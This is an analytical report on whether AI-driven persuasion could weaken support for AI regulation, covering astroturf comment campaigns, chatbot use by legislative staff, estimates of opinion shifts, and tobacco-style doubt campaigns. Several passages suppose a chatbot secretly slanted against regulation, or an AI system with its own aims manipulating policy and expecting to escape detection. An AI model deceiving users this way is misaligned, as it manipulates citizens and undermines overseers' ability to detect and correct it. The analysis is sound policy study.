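Officials can form false impressions of public opinion. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public from 2004 to 2024, and found that the elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. It is less clear that such errors determine policy. The Niskanen Center describes research in which politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles, but correcting the error did not really change the politicians' opinions.

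### Mass comments to regulators

Regulators often invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and campaigns were already flooding regulators with comments before chatbots existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally. One campaign produced more than 8 million, and a college student on the other side produced 7 million with a script. The fraud was easy to detect, Brookings notes, because only 6% of the comments were unique, but a language model can word every comment differently.

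A mass campaign may have changed the outcome of the Southern California vote, though it is disputed whether AI wrote the messages. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the board received more than 20,000 comments against the heater rules, when an agenda item normally attracts a handful. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages.

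The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five answered; two had sent their messages and three knew nothing about them. Five answers are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 messages was fake, especially since people who are surprised to find their name on a letter may be more likely to reply. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people in its database of advocates. If so, a response rate of about 4% would account for all the messages. That is several times the response rate of the AI campaign texts in Wisconsin, but plausible for people who had already joined such a list.

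The board also had other reasons to reject the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments were opposed, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs. Only two votes had to change, so any of these could have been decisive. The consultant who ran the campaign credits CiviClick with making "the ultimate difference", but has a business interest in claiming success.

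Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites newspaper reporting that another AI-equipped platform sent at least 10 emails to Bay Area air regulators in the names of people who had not consented. (The Sierra Club supported the Southern California rules.) In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails backing a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders said they had never written them. Replying exposed the deception because the supposed senders were real people, unlike Kreps and Kriner's fictional constituents.

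None of these campaigns concerned AI policy. The known fake accounts in that debate have mostly sent lawmakers insults on social media. The number of comments alone should also matter less to a federal agency than to a local board. Marcum and Paine, both former federal officials who had to answer public comments, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive and focuses on the substance of the arguments. They add that a large total still attracts press coverage, so it could influence the politicians who oversee the agency.

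### How settled officials' views on AI are

An official who has already voted on several AI bills is presumably harder to persuade than one who has never thought about the subject. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and again a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

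| Share of local officials (%) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated: all | 56 | 74 |
| AI should be regulated: Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| AI should be regulated: Republicans | 43 | 68 |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37 | 22 |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35 | 55 |

These views shifted 18 points towards regulation in a year, which suggests that many of them were not firm. The shift came during a period of dramatic news about AI, not from a persuasion campaign.

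About 52% of the officials also said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, compared with 30% who did. Between a fifth and a quarter answered "don't know" on several of AI's possible effects, including those on inequality and war. Most did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it. Their uncertainty should make them more open to a good briefing, whether it was written by a person or an AI.

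Members of Congress who are drafting AI bills in 2026 probably know much more and have firmer positions, but their staff may still be undecided on details. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. Few people would object to something described as reasonable, and the answer doesn't specify which rules should be federal and which should be left to the states. An adviser could influence that choice without changing anyone's mind about whether to regulate AI.

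### Chatbots in the legislative office

Officials increasingly ask chatbots for advice. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, found that members of Congress and their aides use them for research, speeches, amendments and hearings. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about health programmes on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions, which gave a chatbot some influence over which experts the members heard. House rules forbid letting AI finalize legislation, but nobody the reporters asked knew of a case where this had been enforced.

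State legislatures have adopted AI just as fast. In a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, the share of legislative staff who used AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, and *A State of the Art Welcome* adds that the true figure is probably higher because some staff won't admit it. Time pressure is one reason. South Dakota senator Amber Hulse had two days to review other states' laws on reporting suicide threats and used AI summaries to find where to look, according to News From The States. Kansas lawmakers also mentioned the pace of work, though one representative told reporters that she still read all the testimony herself, according to Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026).

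AI writing has also entered official documents. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a program to distinguish older parliamentary texts from AI-written versions of them, then applied it to British written statements and Swedish motions (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, 2026). The earliest figures in the table predate ChatGPT, so they show how often the program mistakes human writing for AI writing.

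| Texts flagged as AI-written | Earliest period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, text as a whole | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (2026) |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (2026) |
| Sweden, text as a whole | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The researchers searched the texts for any mention of AI assistance and found none. But an aide can have a chatbot polish a finished argument without taking its advice, so these figures don't measure how often AI influenced the content.

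*Who Uses AI in Congress?* looked for AI's influence on lawmakers by running the Congressional Record and every bill from the last two Congresses through an AI detector. In the most recent three months, the detector classified 25% of the documents in the Record as AI-generated. Most were probably tributes and other written additions, since it flagged only about 3% of floor speeches. Within both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than other text, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Substantive bills showed no such shift. Decker, the paper's author, suspects that the difference in the Record reflects the models' writing style and the kinds of text that members hand to AI. He also used Claude to score the texts' ideology, so some of the difference could come from how Claude reads AI prose.

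This is the best evidence so far that AI has not noticeably changed legislation. But it would miss some kinds of influence, such as when a chatbot's summary makes a proposal look unworkable and the office drops it before there is a bill to score.

Kalla's stealth chatbot barely changed ordinary users' views, possibly because they seldom raised the subject. An aide with two days to explain a licensing bill asks about it directly, so a slanted answer could have more influence. But aides are also more likely to check the answer, because an invented law would embarrass their boss. Many told the Post that they knew chatbots sometimes make up bills. Agencies also have a legal reason to be careful. Former officials quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI. These checks are better at catching false statements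 than omissions.

Congress uses chatbots made by companies it is deciding how to regulate. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI helped run ChatGPT training for senior congressional staff. It also reports that in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million. Lobbyists say whom they work for, and legislators can call in someone from the other side, but legislators might not notice if a chatbot's answers favored its maker. There is no evidence that either company has slanted its chatbot's answers to Congress about AI bills.

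Rival advisers protect an official only if they don't all miss the same things. The House has approved just four chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, according to AEI. If a bill's sponsor, its leading opponent and the lobbyists on each side all start from the same few models, a point those models tend to leave out could be missing from every briefing. An aide could find that point by reading the bill, but many aides turn to a chatbot because they don't have time to read it.

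## From shifts in opinion to changes in AI policy

A company or AI system that couldn't persuade officials directly could try to change what voters want. The field studies provide enough figures to estimate roughly how far AI persuasion could move public opinion on regulation. Whether a shift of that size would change the law is a separate question, which political scientists have studied for decades.

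### A worked estimate

The estimate is the number of people reached, times the binary shift in their opinions, times the share of that shift that persists, minus the effect of counter-arguments. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that most studies measure only the effect on each person exposed and neglect how many people are exposed.

Suppose a campaign texts supporters of AI regulation, and a chatbot argues against regulation with anyone who replies. In the midterm campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of voters replied. In Kalla's experiment, one openly persuasive conversation shifted answers by 21 points. Multiplying the two gives 0.36 points, so about 36 of every 10,000 supporters texted would change sides. But only 10% to 20% of the voters who replied stayed engaged. If the chatbot shifted only that group, and by the same 21 points, 4 to 7 of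 every 10,000 supporters texted would change sides.

The 1.7% rate comes from one campaign, and the rate in the Wisconsin court race was 0.9%. Marty Santalucia gave WNYC a much higher rate of 5% to 10%. He also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if he counts only longer exchanges as conversations. At one conversation per hundred people, the shift would be about 0.2 points.

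Online adverts give a similar result. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The paper estimates that showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce 57,000 lasting votes, or 0.04 percentage points. At the prices paid in the study, this would cost about $4 million, which an AI company could easily afford, but the effect would be very small.

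Chen and colleagues' estimate that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than adverts depends heavily on assuming that adverts would keep only 1% of their survey-experiment effect in real life, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest answer given by the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked about adverts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, well below the figure for chatbots, and an outside group would do much better to buy ordinary adverts.

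A company that slants its own chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone. If half of all adults used the chatbot and stealth persuasion shifted their answers by the 1 point Kalla measured, the immediate shift across all adults would be 0.5 points. The table compares this with the text campaign and with an extreme case in which every chatbot openly argues against regulation with the 21% of Americans who use AI, or plan to use it, to learn about candidates or ballot issues.

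| Case | Reach | Shift among supporters reached (points) | Immediate shift among all supporters | Lasting shift among all supporters | Fall in national support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, counting everyone who answers | 1.7% | 21 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Texts, counting only people who stay engaged | 0.17–0.34% | 21 | 0.04–0.07 | about 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| One company's chatbot, slanted in secret | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
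| Every chatbot, arguing openly | 21% | 21 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The lasting shifts are based on 40% of a single conversation's effect remaining after a month, as in the UK experiments. The table applies no fading to the secret slant because the slant continues. Every row is then halved to account for counter-arguments. The halving is a guess, and it may be too large a cut for the secret slant, since nobody replies to an argument they don't know about. The last column reflects that only the 66% of Americans who want more regulation can stop wanting it. The true figure in the third row could be zero, or about three times the one shown.

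None of these shifts would threaten the majority that wants more regulation. To bring support down to 50%, 24% of supporters would have to change their minds permanently, which is more than Kalla's open conversation achieved even on the day it took place. The secretly slanted chatbot would have to convert about 48% of the supporters who used it, compared with the 1% it converted in the experiment. People who stop wanting more regulation may also become neutral rather than want less. Only 12% of Americans want less regulation, so 27% of Americans would have to switch from wanting more to wanting less before the two groups were equal.

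These estimates could be too low if the effects of repeated messages add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. But it calculated that an experiment to test for such a cumulative effect would need an unrealistic number of participants. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could run that experiment but might have little reason to publish the result.

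### How far policy follows opinion

Even a much larger change in opinion might not change the law. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) checked whether the government adopted 1,779 proposed policy changes within four years of pollsters asking Americans about them between 1981 and 2002. It adopted about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority favoured and only about 43% of those that 80% favoured. After Gilens and Page accounted for the views of rich Americans and organized interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

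On those figures, about 30 extra points of support were associated with a 13-point higher chance of adoption, or roughly 0.4 points for each point of support. At that rate, losing 0.17 points of support would lower a bill's chance of passing by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is a correlation across very different policies, so it is a crude guide to any one bill. But the effect would have to be more than 100 times larger for a loss that small to lower the bill's chance by even ten percentage points.

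Other researchers think Gilens and Page underestimated the influence of ordinary citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, point out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals Gilens and Page studied. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell which one the government is listening to. This objection suggests that the average voter has some influence, but it doesn't explain why more than half of the proposals that 80% of people supported failed.

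Persuasion works by changing opinion, and *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined such changes directly. It covered 357 substantial changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest for large, lasting changes on issues the public was following. Politicians sometimes lead opinion, so not all of this agreement reflects voters' influence. The smallest changes in the study were about 6 points, ten times the largest fall in the table above.

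This research repeatedly links the public's influence on policy to how salient an issue is. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with state law on 39 policies. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often on prominent issues. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) studied corporate takeover rules in several rich countries and argued that business lobbies usually win when voters aren't paying attention.

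AI regulation is now prominent as a general subject, which should help its supporters. But most people will never hear about the definitions, deadlines and exemptions in a bill. Lobbyists already have the advantage on these details, and an AI would need to persuade far fewer people to change them.

### The advantage of doing nothing

People who want to stop a new law have an advantage over people who want to pass one. An American bill normally has to get through committees, win a majority in the House and the support of 60 of 100 senators, and avoid a presidential veto. Its opponents can stop it at any of these steps. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington and found that policy on most of them had not changed four years later.

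Congress's record on AI in 2026 fits this pattern. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to allow a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Although about two-thirds of the public favoured more regulation, its opponents could get what they wanted from Congress without changing any voter's mind.

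Doing nothing doesn't always favour the AI industry, though. Once a state has passed an AI law, a company that dislikes it has to persuade the state to repeal it, a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company that wanted such an override would face all the obstacles in Congress that usually protect it from regulation.

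### What tobacco and oil companies needed from the public

Cigarette makers showed how little persuasion it can take to delay regulation. In January 1954, after research had linked smoking to cancer, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research into the question. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how the industry then spent decades paying for studies and promoting scientists who disputed the evidence, which allowed journalists to report a debate. The sentence "Doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 memo written at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson.

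The tobacco industry's campaign did not stop more Americans from accepting that smoking causes lung cancer. In Gallup's polls, the share who believed it rose from 41% in 1954 to about 70% in 1969. But the first federal law on the subject, passed in 1965, only required a mild warning on cigarette packs, and it prevented states from requiring a stronger one. The Food and Drug Administration did not gain authority over cigarettes until 2009. Doubt can't explain all of that delay, because the industry also had millions of addicted customers and loyal legislators from tobacco-growing states.

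Oil companies used a similar method against climate policy. In 1998, a group at the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that counted it as a victory if average citizens recognized "uncertainties" in climate science. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) found that about 80% of ExxonMobil's internal documents and scientific papers accepted that humans were warming the planet. Of its paid opinion articles in newspapers, 12% accepted this and 81% expressed doubt.

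Much of this would also apply to AI. Delay would help the AI industry more because its products change every few months, so a rule that arrives two years late may cover systems that hardly anyone still uses. Doubt would also be easier to create, because experts sincerely disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, whereas tobacco companies had to manufacture a controversy. A chatbot could raise doubts just by accurately quoting the less worried experts.

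A chatbot could also create doubt while appearing fair if it answered every question about an AI bill by saying that experts disagree and more research is needed. An auditor checking for political balance would probably approve of that answer, and on some questions it would be correct. But voters who heard it about every clause might conclude that it was too early to legislate.

Tobacco companies also acted together and denied the danger, whereas AI companies argue with one another about regulation, and some of their leaders describe the danger themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people remain in control of the future. A company whose leaders say this can hardly claim that the risk is imaginary, but it can still say that it supports regulation while objecting to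 each particular bill.

Cigarette makers also needed scientists with established reputations. AI can write a technical report in minutes, but it can't supply a well-known professor to present it to a committee. Investigators learned what the tobacco companies knew largely because people had written it down. If a model developed a slant of its own, there might be no memo to leak, and outsiders would have to test the model to find it.

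### When both sides use AI

Both supporters and opponents of regulation can use persuasive chatbots. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) found that opposing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When some time passed between them, the more recent message usually had more influence. If the same is true of chatbots, the side that reaches voters just before a decision would have an advantage even if its arguments were no better.

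People who want no action also benefit when their message only cancels out the other side's. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Those who also read a petition disputing the statement ended up with roughly the same estimates as before, though the petition convinced few of them that the scientists were wrong. Warning people about such tactics beforehand preserved between a third and two-thirds of the gain.

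Access to the audience can matter more than the size of a campaign. In 1967, American regulators ruled that broadcasters who showed cigarette adverts also had to show anti-smoking messages, and they showed about one message for every three adverts. Annual consumption fell from about 4,300 cigarettes per adult to just under 4,000 by 1970. Congress then banned cigarette adverts from television and radio, most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared with them, and consumption rose slightly. Other things were changing in those years, but the anti-smoking campaign seems to have been effective once it could reach the same viewers as the adverts, despite having less airtime.

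An opponent of the company that runs a chatbot can buy adverts elsewhere or build a rival chatbot, but can't interrupt a user's private conversation with the chatbot about an AI bill. This is the main reason that control of a widely used chatbot could give one side a lasting advantage. Comparing several companies' chatbots would not expose a slant that they all shared, for instance against making developers liable for the harm their models cause. There is no evidence that the companies have coordinated on such a slant.

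Chatbots could also favor one side without anyone slanting them. The study that NOTUS describes found that models explained the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats', which came out "fragmented". The study's explanation was that models reproduce a message better when a party frames it the same way in campaign material, official records and news coverage. Supporters of AI regulation include people worried about jobs, children, electricity bills and extinction. This range of concerns helps in polls, but a chatbot asked why AI needs regulating may list unrelated complaints. If the industry agreed on one message, such as the need to stay ahead of China, chatbots might convey it more clearly.

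### When the persuasion comes to light

People who discover that a company or AI system has tried to manipulate them may want more regulation than before. Even a small backlash of this kind could cancel the effect of a slant. In the table above, the secretly slanted chatbot lowered national support for regulation by 0.17 points. Support would recover if half of all adults heard about the slant and one in a hundred of the non-supporters among them came to support regulation.

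News of a campaign can easily reach more people than the campaign did, as probably happened with the Chinese posts about data centres. Exposing deception can also itself persuade people. In 2000, a national campaign called "truth" began showing American teenagers adverts that attacked tobacco companies for deceiving people. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) attributed about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign.

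There is much less evidence on AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who read a chatbot's hidden instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but the experiment did not ask them about regulating AI companies. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a foundation of American political consultants in which voters distrusted videos, some real and some fake, significantly more when they carried an AI disclaimer. If people learn to suspect everything, honest campaigners for regulation could lose as much as the industry.

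Among the consultants, 20% of Republicans, 11% of Democrats and 6% of nonpartisans considered it ethical to make an entire campaign advert with AI without telling the public.

Support for regulation is already high, so backlash would probably do more to make people care about the issue than to add supporters. A scandal gives supporters a reason to phone their representatives, and gives legislators a reason to hold hearings. The threat of backlash should deter a company with a valuable brand more than it deters a foreign government. It might not deter an AI system that had its own aims and expected to escape detection.

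Exposure can also come too late. Leaked documents and lawsuits revealed in the 1990s how much the tobacco companies had known, and in 1998, 44 years after the Frank Statement, they agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion. In AI policy, a slant that came to light even two years after a vote might already have changed the outcome.

### Where a small shift could matter

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by two Democrats and a Republican in December 2026, shows which shifts in opinion could affect a law. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills on advanced AI. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The bill would also let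 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow.

A small change in national opinion would hardly affect a bill's chances. An average House district has about 600,000 adults, so a fall of 0.17 percentage points is about 1,000 people. A district poll with a margin of error of several points could not detect it, and the member of Congress would have no other way to notice. Those 1,000 people would matter much more if they would otherwise have phoned the member's office. In the New Hampshire trial, an average of three messages per legislator was enough to change votes, though members of Congress receive far more mail.

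Changes of opinion among a few legislators would matter most. The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, and would need several Republican senators to reach 60 votes. The FRONTIER Act shows how much one or two people can change. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored it, with another Republican and the Democrat Lori Trahan among its supporters. By December, Trahan had a revised version that left stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte had not backed it, though the two were still talking. Nothing suggests that AI persuasion played any part in this. But an adviser, human or AI, who helped Obernolte decide could influence the bill more than a campaign that reached millions of voters.

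Some of the draft's most important details would never appear in a poll. The bill would allow CAISI to limit the growth of AI's abilities but would not require it to. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month a new president takes office, and that president's officials would decide whether to use them. An amendment that added another year or narrowed the definition of "abilities" could weaken the bill a great deal without reducing public support for it.

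Most of the public has never heard of the limits on AI's growth, so a company that hoped to remove them would gain little from using chatbots to argue with the public about them. Voters might care about the limits if they knew about them. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll, commissioned by their own publication, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.
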